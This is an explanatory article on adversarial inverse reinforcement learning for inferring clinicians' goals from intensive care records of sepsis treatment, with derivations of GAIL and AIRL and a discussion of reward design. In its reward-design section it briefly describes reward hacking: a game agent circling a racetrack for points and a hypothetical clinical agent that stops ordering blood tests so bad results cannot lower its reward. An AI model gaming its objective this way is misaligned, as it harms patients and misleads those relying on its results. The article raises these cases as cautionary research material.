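# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for clinical decisions: recovering reward functions from intensive care records

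## Treatment records as decisions, and why researchers infer a reward from them

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers a decision-maker's goals from records of their decisions. It expresses those goals as a reward function, a formula that scores each situation (and sometimes each action), and it assumes that the decision-maker acts to get a high total score over time. The word "adversarial" refers to how the method finds this formula. A classifier learns to tell real decisions from simulated ones, and researchers then extract the reward from the classifier. Researchers apply AIRL to intensive care because staff there chart treatment almost hour by hour, and because clinicians find it hard to write down everything they are trying to achieve. Nobody can look up the true reward, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding what would count as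 evidence that an inferred reward is right.

### The patient and the two treatments

Most of the clinical studies concern low blood pressure (hypotension), often in patients with sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection and reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. If the circulation also fails, the patient has septic shock, which has a hospital mortality of over 40% according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Clinicians track blood pressure as mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg).

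Intravenous fluids raise blood pressure by filling the circulation, and vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either can cause harm. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours when sepsis has left the tissues with too little blood, and a vasopressor if pressure remains low after fluids. The initial target in septic shock is 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over.

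These instructions leave room for judgement. SCCM rates the evidence for the fluid volume as low-certainty and the evidence for giving fluids before vasopressors as very low. After the first 30 mL/kg, it accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Two competent intensivists can therefore treat the same patient differently, and their actual decisions contain information that the guideline lacks.

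### From a chart to a sequence of decisions

The usual source of such records is MIMIC, a public family of de-identified databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes records of more than forty thousand critical care patients from 2001 to 2012. The records include bedside vital signs taken about once an hour, laboratory results, medications, staff notes and deaths, including those after discharge. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022.

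Some details of how the records were kept matter for inferring clinicians' intentions. Fluid is half of the treatment decision under study, but the hospital changed its charting software during the MIMIC-III years, and the two systems stored fluid intake so differently that the curators kept the data in separate tables. MIMIC-IV has a code for the staff member who entered each item, but that person may not have carried out the procedure, let alone chosen it.

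To make a chart usable by an algorithm, researchers divide the stay into equal blocks of time and record the patient's condition (the state) and treatment (the action) for each block. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez use 30-minute blocks in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. The AI Clinician, a treatment-recommending system from Imperial College London, uses four-hour blocks. A state can be a list of measurements or a category. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician's designers used categories, sorting the blocks of 17,083 MIMIC-III patients into 750 clusters and treating each cluster as one state.

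The actions usually form a grid of 25, with five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, build theirs in the common way, with one level for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. If the levels run from 0 to 4, each action's number in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's scheme is five times the fluid level plus the vasopressor level. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a higher score on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) is worse. An invented patient's record over sixteen hours might look like this.

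| Four-hour block | Mean pressure (mm Hg) | Lactate | SOFA | Fluid level | Vasopressor level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 4.1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 61 | 3.6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 67 | 2.7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 72 | 2.0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full sequence of rows is called a trajectory, and it simplifies the care it records. A nurse may raise a dose and lower it again within one four-hour block, but the table will show a single level. The actions are also very unevenly distributed. In the records used in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. A model that never recommended a vasopressor would therefore agree with those clinicians on the vasopressor half of the decision in about 85% of cases, so when a study reports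 that its model often matched the doctors, the match rate may partly reflect how rarely they used some treatments.

### The Markov decision process

The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ one step later. R(s, a) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

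A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each treatment in each state. Its worth is the expected value of the return, the discounted sum of rewards over the stay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

An optimal policy maximizes the expected return. Many algorithms find one using the action value Q(s, a), the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best treatment in state s has the highest Q.

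The choice of γ strongly affects how much later outcomes count in the current decision. With γ = 0.99, the AI Clinician's setting, a penalty of −100 for a death eighteen blocks (three days) ahead counts as about −83. With γ = 0.9 it counts as −15, and a few hours of comfort could outweigh the later death.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the history doesn't help predict the next state. This is a strong assumption for patients, since a pressure of 61 and rising has different implications from a pressure of 61 and falling. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that the assumption can still hold if the state includes a summary of the history. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez make the simpler assumption that the latest raw measurements are enough, and they acknowledge that clinicians also act on information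 missing from the data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes R as given and searches for a good π. Somebody has to supply R.

### Writing the reward by hand

Survival is the obvious candidate for the reward. The AI Clinician's designers gave +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis, −100 for one who died, and zero everywhere else. Riachi and colleagues see it as an advantage that such rewards are simple and hard to misspecify. But a three-day stay contains eighteen decisions and only one nonzero reward, at the end, so the algorithm must work out which decisions led to it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also criticises this lack of feedback along the way. A survival reward also ignores length of stay and cost, and it gives the full reward to a policy that keeps patients alive by treating them far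 more aggressively than anyone would want, a danger that Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) raise in *medR*.

Even the date at which to measure survival is open to dispute. Xu and colleagues use survival to discharge from intensive care in their baseline. They argue that a policy penalised for a death sixty days later might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

A blood pressure target gives feedback at every step. Xu and colleagues describe a rule that gives a reward of +1 whenever mean pressure is between 70 and 80, and warn that it may lead a policy to do whatever raises the pressure. For the invented patient above, the rule gives no reward until block 4, when the pressure reaches 72, just as the clinician is cutting the vasopressor because the patient no longer needs so much. Training a policy on this rule would encourage it to keep the drug running.

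It is also unclear whether higher pressure helps. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* compares three large randomised trials of pressure targets. SEPSISPAM and OPTPRESS compared a target of 65–70 with one of 80–85, and the 65 trial compared 60–65 with usual care. OPTPRESS was stopped early because more patients were dying in the high-target group (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025, *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients*). There was no such excess in the other two trials, and one possible explanation is that the OPTPRESS clinicians used a lot of vasopressor to reach the higher target.

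When clinicians state the goal of a treatment, they may forget to mention the need to limit the dose. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez describe an intensivist who, when asked about the goal, explains that a vasopressor is there to raise blood pressure. The intensivist is also keeping the dose low to avoid the drug's own risks, but leaves that out because it seems too obvious to mention. An algorithm given only the stated goal has no information about this second aim.

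Organ-failure scores are meant to capture more of a patient's condition. SOFA runs from 0 to 24, with up to four points for each organ system, and *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) prefers it to mortality because it responds to the patient's condition at each moment. One popular formula, still used in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), combines SOFA with lactate. At each step, it subtracts from the reward 0.125 for every point SOFA rises, 0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, and 2 × tanh(change in lactate). The tanh function flattens out, so no single lactate reading can dominate. Survival adds 15 at the end and death subtracts 15.

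Under these weights, a one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.52. The SOFA score would have to rise by twelve points in one step, half of the entire scale, to lower it by the same amount. Some clinicians might defend that weighting, but it is hard to believe that many of them have it in mind at the bedside.

The cardiovascular part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In the table, SOFA rises from 8 to 10 between blocks 2 and 3 because the clinician has started the drug, even though pressure and lactate both improve. A policy can therefore gain reward by withholding a vasopressor, whether or not that helps the patient. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) discourages vasopressor use further by adding an explicit penalty. This makes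 the intensivist's unspoken preference explicit, but the designer chose the size of the penalty. *TECM* (2025) describes the whole-number score as too crude to register how a patient changed after treatment, and replaces it with a smoothed version.

At least one SOFA-based reward has contributed to a bad policy. Riachi and colleagues describe a study in which the reward penalised high and rising SOFA scores, and the learned policy recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. The reward was only part of the cause. Clinicians had treated nearly all the severe cases aggressively, and those patients had high scores despite treatment. The data contained no untreated severe cases to show the algorithm that leaving such patients untreated is worse.

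Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much these choices matter for ventilator settings in COVID-19 patients. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions, using six weightings of short-term signs against final outcomes, and evaluated each model with and without a restriction on abrupt changes of setting. Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well at first, but 44% of those were suboptimal when rescored under the other weightings. These are estimates from old records, so they do not establish which policies would have harmed anyone, but they do show that whether a policy was rated good often depended on the weights its designer chose.

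AI safety researchers know the general form of this problem, in which an agent that pursues a wrongly specified goal can do harm while scoring well. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez cite that literature as a reason to infer clinicians' goals from data. Riachi and colleagues repeat its best-known example, a game-playing agent that circled a racetrack collecting points and never finished the race. They add a medical example, in which an agent that chooses tests as well as treatments might stop ordering blood tests because a bad result would lower its reward.

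### Copying the clinician or inferring the goal

Behaviour cloning is one way round the problem, because it needs neither a reward nor a theory of what clinicians wanted. It uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the clinician's treatment from the state, choosing the policy π that maximises Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over all recorded decisions.

Imitation learning methods produce a policy that behaves like the demonstrator. They include behavioral cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the policy against a classifier. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same records to infer a reward function instead. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) is the variant that gets its reward from a classifier like GAIL's.

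Inferring a reward is harder than cloning a policy, but Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez argue that goals carry over to new situations better than rules do. A cloned policy may contain a rule like "if the pressure is low, give a vasopressor", which works until the patients or the available drugs change. An agent that has the goal can work out a new response. This is a hope about IRL in general, and it depends on having recovered the right goal.

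IRL also requires more assumptions than cloning does, including that the recorded decisions were optimal, or nearly so, for some reward. Yet the "clinician" in MIMIC is a blend of many people, who may have wanted different things. Riachi and colleagues observe that when a very sick patient does badly despite good care, an algorithm that treats the stay as a demonstration of success may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Several different rewards can also fit the same decisions equally well.

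### Two uses for a learned reward

Clinicians can read a learned reward as a description of their own practice. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez hope it will remind experts of goals they forgot to state, help them weigh one goal against another, and let them check whether their behaviour matches their intentions. Riachi and colleagues suggest comparing doctors or hospitals. A clinician who treats early may put more weight on prevention, and one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. To judge whether the description is accurate, researchers need to know whether the reward predicts decisions about patients the algorithm never saw, whether it comes out the same when they run the method again, and whether intensivists recognise it. They do not need to know whether the patients did well, because a reward can accurately describe bad practice.

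Engineers who want to use the reward to train a new policy need evidence about patients. Riachi and colleagues point out that the reason to train a new policy is to improve on current care, yet IRL assumes that current care is optimal. Keeping only the stays that ended well does not solve this, because it excludes many of the sickest patients, for whom advice would be most valuable. Riachi and colleagues still think a learned reward is a useful starting point, because a safe policy must stay close to what clinicians already do, so its reward should be close to the clinicians' reward.

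Suppose that clinicians in one unit keep mean arterial pressure near 75 mmHg out of habit, and that 65 would serve their patients just as well with less vasopressor. A perfect IRL method would return a reward that favours 75. That reward would accurately show the staff what their practice favours, but a policy trained on it would keep pressures near 75 more consistently than the staff had, and give more vasopressor to do so.

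## How a discriminator and a generator yield a reward

AIRL combines a statistical model of imperfect decision-makers with a way of training two models against each other. The statistical model turns any proposed reward into a probability for each treatment. The training searches for a reward whose probabilities reproduce the clinicians' records.

### Better treatments are exponentially more likely

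If we assumed that clinicians always give the treatment with the highest Q, a single slip in the records would rule out almost every sensible reward. The usual remedy is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced and which Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the decision-maker maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(a | s), which is zero when one treatment is certain and largest when all treatments are equally likely. Under this model a clinician usually gives the best treatment, sometimes a slightly worse one, and very rarely a terrible one.

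In symbols, with r for the reward:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states)

Q and V now include future randomness bonuses as well as future rewards. V(s) is a "soft" maximum, a little above the largest Q in that state. The advantage, A(s, a), is Q(s, a) − V(s). In this model it is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and the treatments clinicians prefer have advantages closer to zero.

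Suppose the Q for giving a vasopressor is 1.39 higher than the Q for withholding it. The odds of giving it are then e^1.39, or 4 to 1, so clinicians give the drug 80% of the time. If the gap doubles, the odds become 16 to 1, and they give it 94% of the time. The scale of the reward therefore affects behaviour, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

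The more consistently clinicians choose one action over another, the larger the difference in value the model infers. This is a problem when hospital records pool clinicians who follow different practices. If half the intensivists on a unit always start a vasopressor at 60 mm Hg and the other half never do, the records show a rate of 50%, and the fitted model will imply that everyone is indifferent.

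To fit the reward, researchers adjust its parameters until the recorded trajectories are as likely as possible. For example, the reward might be a weighted sum of features, such as hours above 65 mm Hg and total vasopressor dose. Researchers raise a feature's weight if the clinicians' patients show more of that feature on average than patients simulated under the model's policy, lower it if they show less, and stop when the averages match. Most of the computation goes into producing the simulated patients, because researchers must solve a full reinforcement learning problem to find the policy for each trial reward.

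"Causal" means that the bonus covers only the choice of treatment, not the luck in how the patient responds. An older version, maximum entropy IRL, makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, which is correct only when each action has one certain result. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the error with an agent that can reach a goal by a slow, certain route or by a shortcut that fails half the time, with a reward of −100 for failure. In the older model, the agent can select the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. If the discount factor is small enough, the model predicts that the agent will gamble, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. Patients' responses are uncertain too, and several main results about AIRL hold only for deterministic environments.

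### Matching the clinicians' decisions with GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only needs a policy should go to the expense of learning a reward first. Their answer relies on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy leads to each combination of state and treatment, with later steps discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

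Suppose that under some policy 30% of patients are in a particular low-pressure state in the first block, 20% in the second, and none afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.498. If the policy gives a vasopressor in that state 80% of the time, the occupancy of "this state, vasopressor" is about 0.40. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1 over all state-action combinations, making it a probability distribution.

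The occupancy measure describes both the states a policy leads patients into and the actions it takes there. Behaviour cloning fits only the actions. A small mistake by a cloned policy can push a simulated patient into a state that is rare in the records, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to make another mistake. Ho and Ermon argue that cloning tends to need a lot of data because these errors compound.

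Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with the same occupancy measure make the same choices in every state they visit. They add that the policies may still differ in states they don't visit. In intensive care, clinicians treat nearly all severely ill patients, so the unvisited states probably include some that these patients would reach only if they went untreated.

Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL may choose any reward whatever, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward works like a set of prices, one for each combination of state and treatment, that makes the match come out. But exact matching is unwise with a finite set of records. Most combinations never appear in them, and an exact match would forbid all of those. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise the mismatch instead,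 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, this is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

It is zero only when p and q are identical. Computing it directly would require the occupancy of every combination, but a classifier can estimate it from samples. This is the principle of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's probability that a decision came from the clinicians. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite label, so their D is the probability that it came from the generator.) Training minimises the loss

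L = −(average of log D over clinicians' decisions) − (average of log(1 − D) over the generator's decisions)

The optimal discriminator outputs D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the clinicians' occupancy measure. Its loss is log 4 − 2 × JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_π. A discriminator that can do no better than guess has a loss of log 4, about 1.386. The further the optimal discriminator's loss falls below this value, the more the two sets of decisions differ.

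GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and training the generator on a reward of −log(1 − D), which is high for decisions that resemble the clinicians'. Researchers do not have to choose which features to compare, because the discriminator learns which differences matter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a statistical result that makes this precise. With enough data, training against a logistic discriminator amounts to matching averages with the best possible weighting.

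In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated physical tasks, GAIL beat behaviour cloning on most tasks and almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the more complex ones. It needed about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and a program cannot practise this way on patients.

### Why GAIL leaves no usable reward

When GAIL succeeds, the generator's decisions have the same distribution as the clinicians', and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every treatment in every state. The reward −log(1 − D) is then always 0.69, whether a dose is sensible or dangerous, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing about treatment.

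A policy trained on a reward that is always positive might learn something about length of stay, because the reward adds up over time and the policy can raise its total by prolonging the simulated stay. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a common flaw in IRL software. In some simulated tasks, a constant positive reward until the episode ends is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent, because the task mostly requires not falling over.

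Stopping GAIL early does not solve the problem. Before the optimum, D depends on how often the clinicians make a decision relative to the generator at that point in training, so it would rate a good treatment poorly if that generator overused it. For these reasons, GAIL's users keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

### Putting the policy's probabilities into the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to keep the reward. The ideal discriminator for a trajectory τ is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the probability of the trajectory in the real data and q is its probability under the generator. Most GANs cannot calculate q, so the discriminator has to learn the whole fraction. When the generator is a policy, q can be calculated, so Finn and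 colleagues insert it into the formula and leave only p for the network to learn.

The discriminator models p(τ), the probability of a trajectory τ in the demonstrations, as exp(−c(τ)) / Z. This is the form that maximum entropy IRL uses, where c is a cost (the negative of a reward) and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best discriminator of this kind has exp(−c(τ)) / Z = p(τ) for any generator, so the correct c stays the same as the generator changes during training.

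Finn and colleagues then proved that training this GAN is the same as fitting maximum entropy IRL by sampling. The best value of Z is the standard sampling estimate of the normalising constant, and with that value the discriminator's loss and the IRL likelihood have the same gradient. The generator minimises its expected cost minus its entropy (plus a constant), which is the demonstrator's objective under the statistical model. The generator also saves computation, because it supplies the simulated trajectories and needs only a small update after each change in the cost.

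If the policy's probabilities are available, it could instead be trained by behaviour cloning, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded decisions most likely. Finn and colleagues argue that this maximum likelihood approach works badly when the policy is too simple for the data. Suppose some clinicians give fluid generously and others sparingly, and a policy describes the dose with a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood will centre the curve on a middle dose that neither group gives, while adversarial training tends to settle on one of the real practices and neglect the other. This difference matters less with 25 separate dose levels, since a policy can then put probability on both practices and little in between.

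In the trajectory version, modest differences between the policies at each step multiply into enormous ratios over a stay, and estimates that depend on these ratios are very noisy. For example, if clinicians give a vasopressor 80% of the time in each block and the generator gives it 50% of the time, eighteen consecutive blocks of treatment are 1.6¹⁸, or about 4,700, times as likely under the clinicians' policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented this version, found that it learned poorly, and replaced it with a discriminator that judges one step at a time.

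### AIRL's discriminator

The one-step discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the generator's own probability of the treatment. AIRL trains the generator on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Since

1 − D(s, a) = π(a | s) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

the two denominators cancel, leaving

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

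The average of −log π over the generator's own choices is the entropy bonus from maximum causal entropy IRL. The generator is therefore solving that model's decision problem, with f as the reward.

At the optimum the generator has the clinicians' policy, π_E, and D is 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But D can equal 0.5 only if exp(f(s, a)) = π(a | s), and π is now π_E. Hence

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = A(s, a)

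The last step uses the statistical model, in which a treatment's log-probability equals its advantage. AIRL can recover f because its discriminator's formula keeps f separate from π, while GAIL's discriminator represents only their combined effect.

Until the generator reaches the optimum, the best f is log π_E(a | s) plus an extra term, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the clinicians' patients and the generator's patients are in state s. The extra term arises because the ideal D compares occupancy measures, which include how often each state comes up, while AIRL's formula contains only the probability of the treatment. The term is the same for every treatment in a state, so it does not affect the comparison between treatments there, but it rewards the generator for steering patients towards states that are common in the records. It disappears once the two sets of patients are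 in each state equally often.

### A worked example

In one state, for example, clinicians might give a vasopressor 80% of the time while the generator currently gives it 50% of the time, with both reaching the state equally often. When f is at its optimum, exp(f) is 0.8 for giving the drug and 0.2 for withholding it. D is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for giving it and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for withholding it. The generator's reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for giving it and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for withholding it.

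The generator gets a higher reward for giving the drug, so its next update raises the probability of giving it. The rewards change as that probability changes.

| Generator gives drug | D, give | D, withhold | Reward, give | Reward, withhold | f, give | f, withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 65% | 0.552 | 0.364 | 0.21 | −0.56 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
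| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

At 80% both rewards are zero, so they no longer shift the generator. If an update overshoots to 90%, withholding has the higher reward, which moves the generator back toward 80%. The two f columns never change, and they differ by 1.39, the same gap in Q that produced odds of 4 to 1 earlier.

With the same discriminator outputs, GAIL's reward would be 0.96 for giving the drug at the 50% stage and 0.34 for withholding it. Both are positive, even though the generator withholds the drug far too often. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that, in general, AIRL's reward encourages decisions that the generator makes less often than the expert and equally discourages those it makes more often, while GAIL's gives an incentive only for decisions the generator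 makes too rarely.

The balance at 80% depends on counting the entropy bonus once. Some policy-optimisation algorithms, including the popular soft actor-critic, add their own bonus. If that second bonus had a weight of 1, the generator in this example would settle at 67%, because the extra randomness would add more to its total reward than a closer match would. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show mathematically that the second bonus also makes the recovered reward depend partly on the learned policy. They recommend soft actor-critic for copying behaviour and proximal policy optimisation for recovering a reward.

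### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

An f that equals log π_E is correct but adds little, because behaviour cloning estimates the same quantity without a generator. Fu and colleagues call it a heavily "entangled" reward because it scores each treatment by what an optimal decision-maker would do under the demonstrator's conditions. If bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic, such a reward would still favour the drug. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that the discriminator's real task is to divide the advantage into a reward and a shaping term.

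Fu and colleagues build that division into the discriminator by requiring

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g(s) is the reward for being in state s, and h(s) is the state's long-run value, including what is likely to follow. The shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) therefore measures how much a step improved or worsened the patient's prospects. After training, researchers keep g as the inferred reward and discard h.

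This form comes from the definition of the advantage. If each treatment has one certain result and the true reward depends only on the state, then Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The two expressions match term by term, with g in place of r and h in place of V. Whether training makes g the true reward depends on how states connect, and the conditions are strict.

Discarding the shaping term does not change which policy is best in the environment where the reward was learned. Over three steps, the discounted shaping terms are

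(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + γ²(γh(s₃) − h(s₂)) = γ³h(s₃) − h(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. The first depends only on the starting state, which no treatment can alter, and the last shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding any term of this form to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also showed that, without knowledge of how states follow one another, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so.

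In the vasopressor example, suppose that giving the drug raises mean pressure from 56 to 67 and that withholding it leaves the pressure at 56. The difference in f between the two choices is 1.39. Since g(56) appears in both and cancels, this difference equals γ(h(67) − h(56)). With γ = 0.99, h is 1.40 higher at 67 than at 56. The clinicians' preference in this one state is therefore evidence about the value of reaching 67, but not about g(56). To learn g, the discriminator has to combine evidence from many connected states and separate out how much of each state's long-run value comes from the state itself.

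A reward that depends only on the state, g(s), also cannot represent the intensivist's preference for a low vasopressor dose unless the patient's state includes the dose. Fu and colleagues allow g(s, a) as an alternative, which can score the dose directly, but their proof that AIRL recovers the true reward applies only to g(s).

Uncertain responses to treatment create another difficulty. If two patients in the same state receive the same drug and only one responds, their next states differ, and so do their values of f. Fu and colleagues treat each value as a single noisy sample of the advantage. Gleave and Toyer warn that when different treatments can lead to the same next state, there may be no function of the current and next state that equals the advantage in every case.

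### The training loop

Training starts with the clinicians' trajectories, an untrained generator and an untrained discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the generator to collect a set of simulated trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate the clinicians' steps from the generator's. This changes g and h, while π(a | s) is calculated from the current generator.
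3. Calculate the reward f − log π for each of the generator's steps.
4. Update the generator with a policy-optimisation algorithm, so that it earns more of this reward.

Nobody can carry out step 1 on real patients, so the clinical versions need a substitute for it.

In step 2, each clinician decision raises f in proportion to 1 − D, and each generator decision lowers it in proportion to D. If exp(f) starts at 0.5 for both choices in the vasopressor example, D is also 0.5 for both. For giving the drug, the increase is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the decrease is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so f rises. For withholding it, the increase is 0.10 and the decrease is 0.25, so f falls. The increases and decreases balance when exp(f) reaches 0.8 for giving the drug and 0.2 for withholding it.

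This update resembles the rule for feature weights in maximum entropy IRL, which also raises the score of whatever clinicians do more often than the model does. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two updates point in the same direction if f is already the advantage function for some reward, the generator is the best policy for that reward, the result of each action is certain, and there is no discounting. They add that f may never be an advantage function during training, so the proof helps to explain why AIRL often works but does not show that it will converge.

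AIRL's loss covers only the steps before a trajectory ends, so the method cannot learn a reward for the ending itself. Gleave and Toyer note that software often implicitly sets this reward to zero. An intensive care stay can end in discharge or death, and unless researchers add those outcomes as states, g can differ between them only through the measurements that come just before.

### When the discriminator is too strong or too weak

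A discriminator that is too strong memorises the recorded patients. It assigns a D near 1 to every recorded decision and near 0 to every decision the generator makes, including ones a clinician could easily have made. In the original form of GAN training, this leaves the generator with almost no signal, as Finn and colleagues point out. AIRL's reward does not flatten out in the same way, but it becomes extreme. A D of 0.001 corresponds to a reward of −6.9. If nearly all of the generator's decisions score about −6.9, the generator can't learn which were closer to good care. The learned f is equally useless to a clinician, because it reflects which patients were in the dataset.

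Researchers can hold the discriminator back in several ways. Zhang and colleagues update the generator several times for each round of discriminator training. In four simulated tasks their version learned faster than a standard one, but it also used a different optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra updates. The evidence is broader for regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its data too closely. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Two standard techniques, dropout and weight decay, often worked about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training.

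A discriminator can also be too weak to distinguish the generator's decisions from the clinicians' yet. Its rewards are then noisy, and the generator can score well with behaviour that no clinician would recognise. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, attributes this weakness to training the discriminator only once per policy update. Its remedies are to train the discriminator several times per update, reuse old samples and cap the size of the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), also on language models, trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps.

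These remedies are opposites, since Zhang and colleagues give the generator extra updates and the language-model work gives them to the discriminator. Researchers have to find the right balance by experiment because it depends on how much data there is and how quickly each model learns. In a benchmark task, they can check their settings against the true reward. With hospital records, they can only check whether the generator's decisions resemble the clinicians', and a close match does not guarantee that the recovered reward is good.

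The discriminator can also lose what it learned earlier. Early in training, a generator might give the maximum vasopressor dose to stable patients, and the discriminator will learn to give that decision a low score. Once the generator stops, the discriminator no longer sees examples of it, and the score can drift upwards. This does little harm to a finished generator, but a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward may try the maximum dose again and no longer be penalized for it.

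Fu and colleagues reduce this forgetting by also training the discriminator on samples from the generator's previous 20 iterations. This makes the formula slightly inexact, since π(a | s) in the denominator describes only the current generator and some of the samples came from older ones. Finn and colleagues suggest using the combined probabilities of the past generators when old samples are kept.

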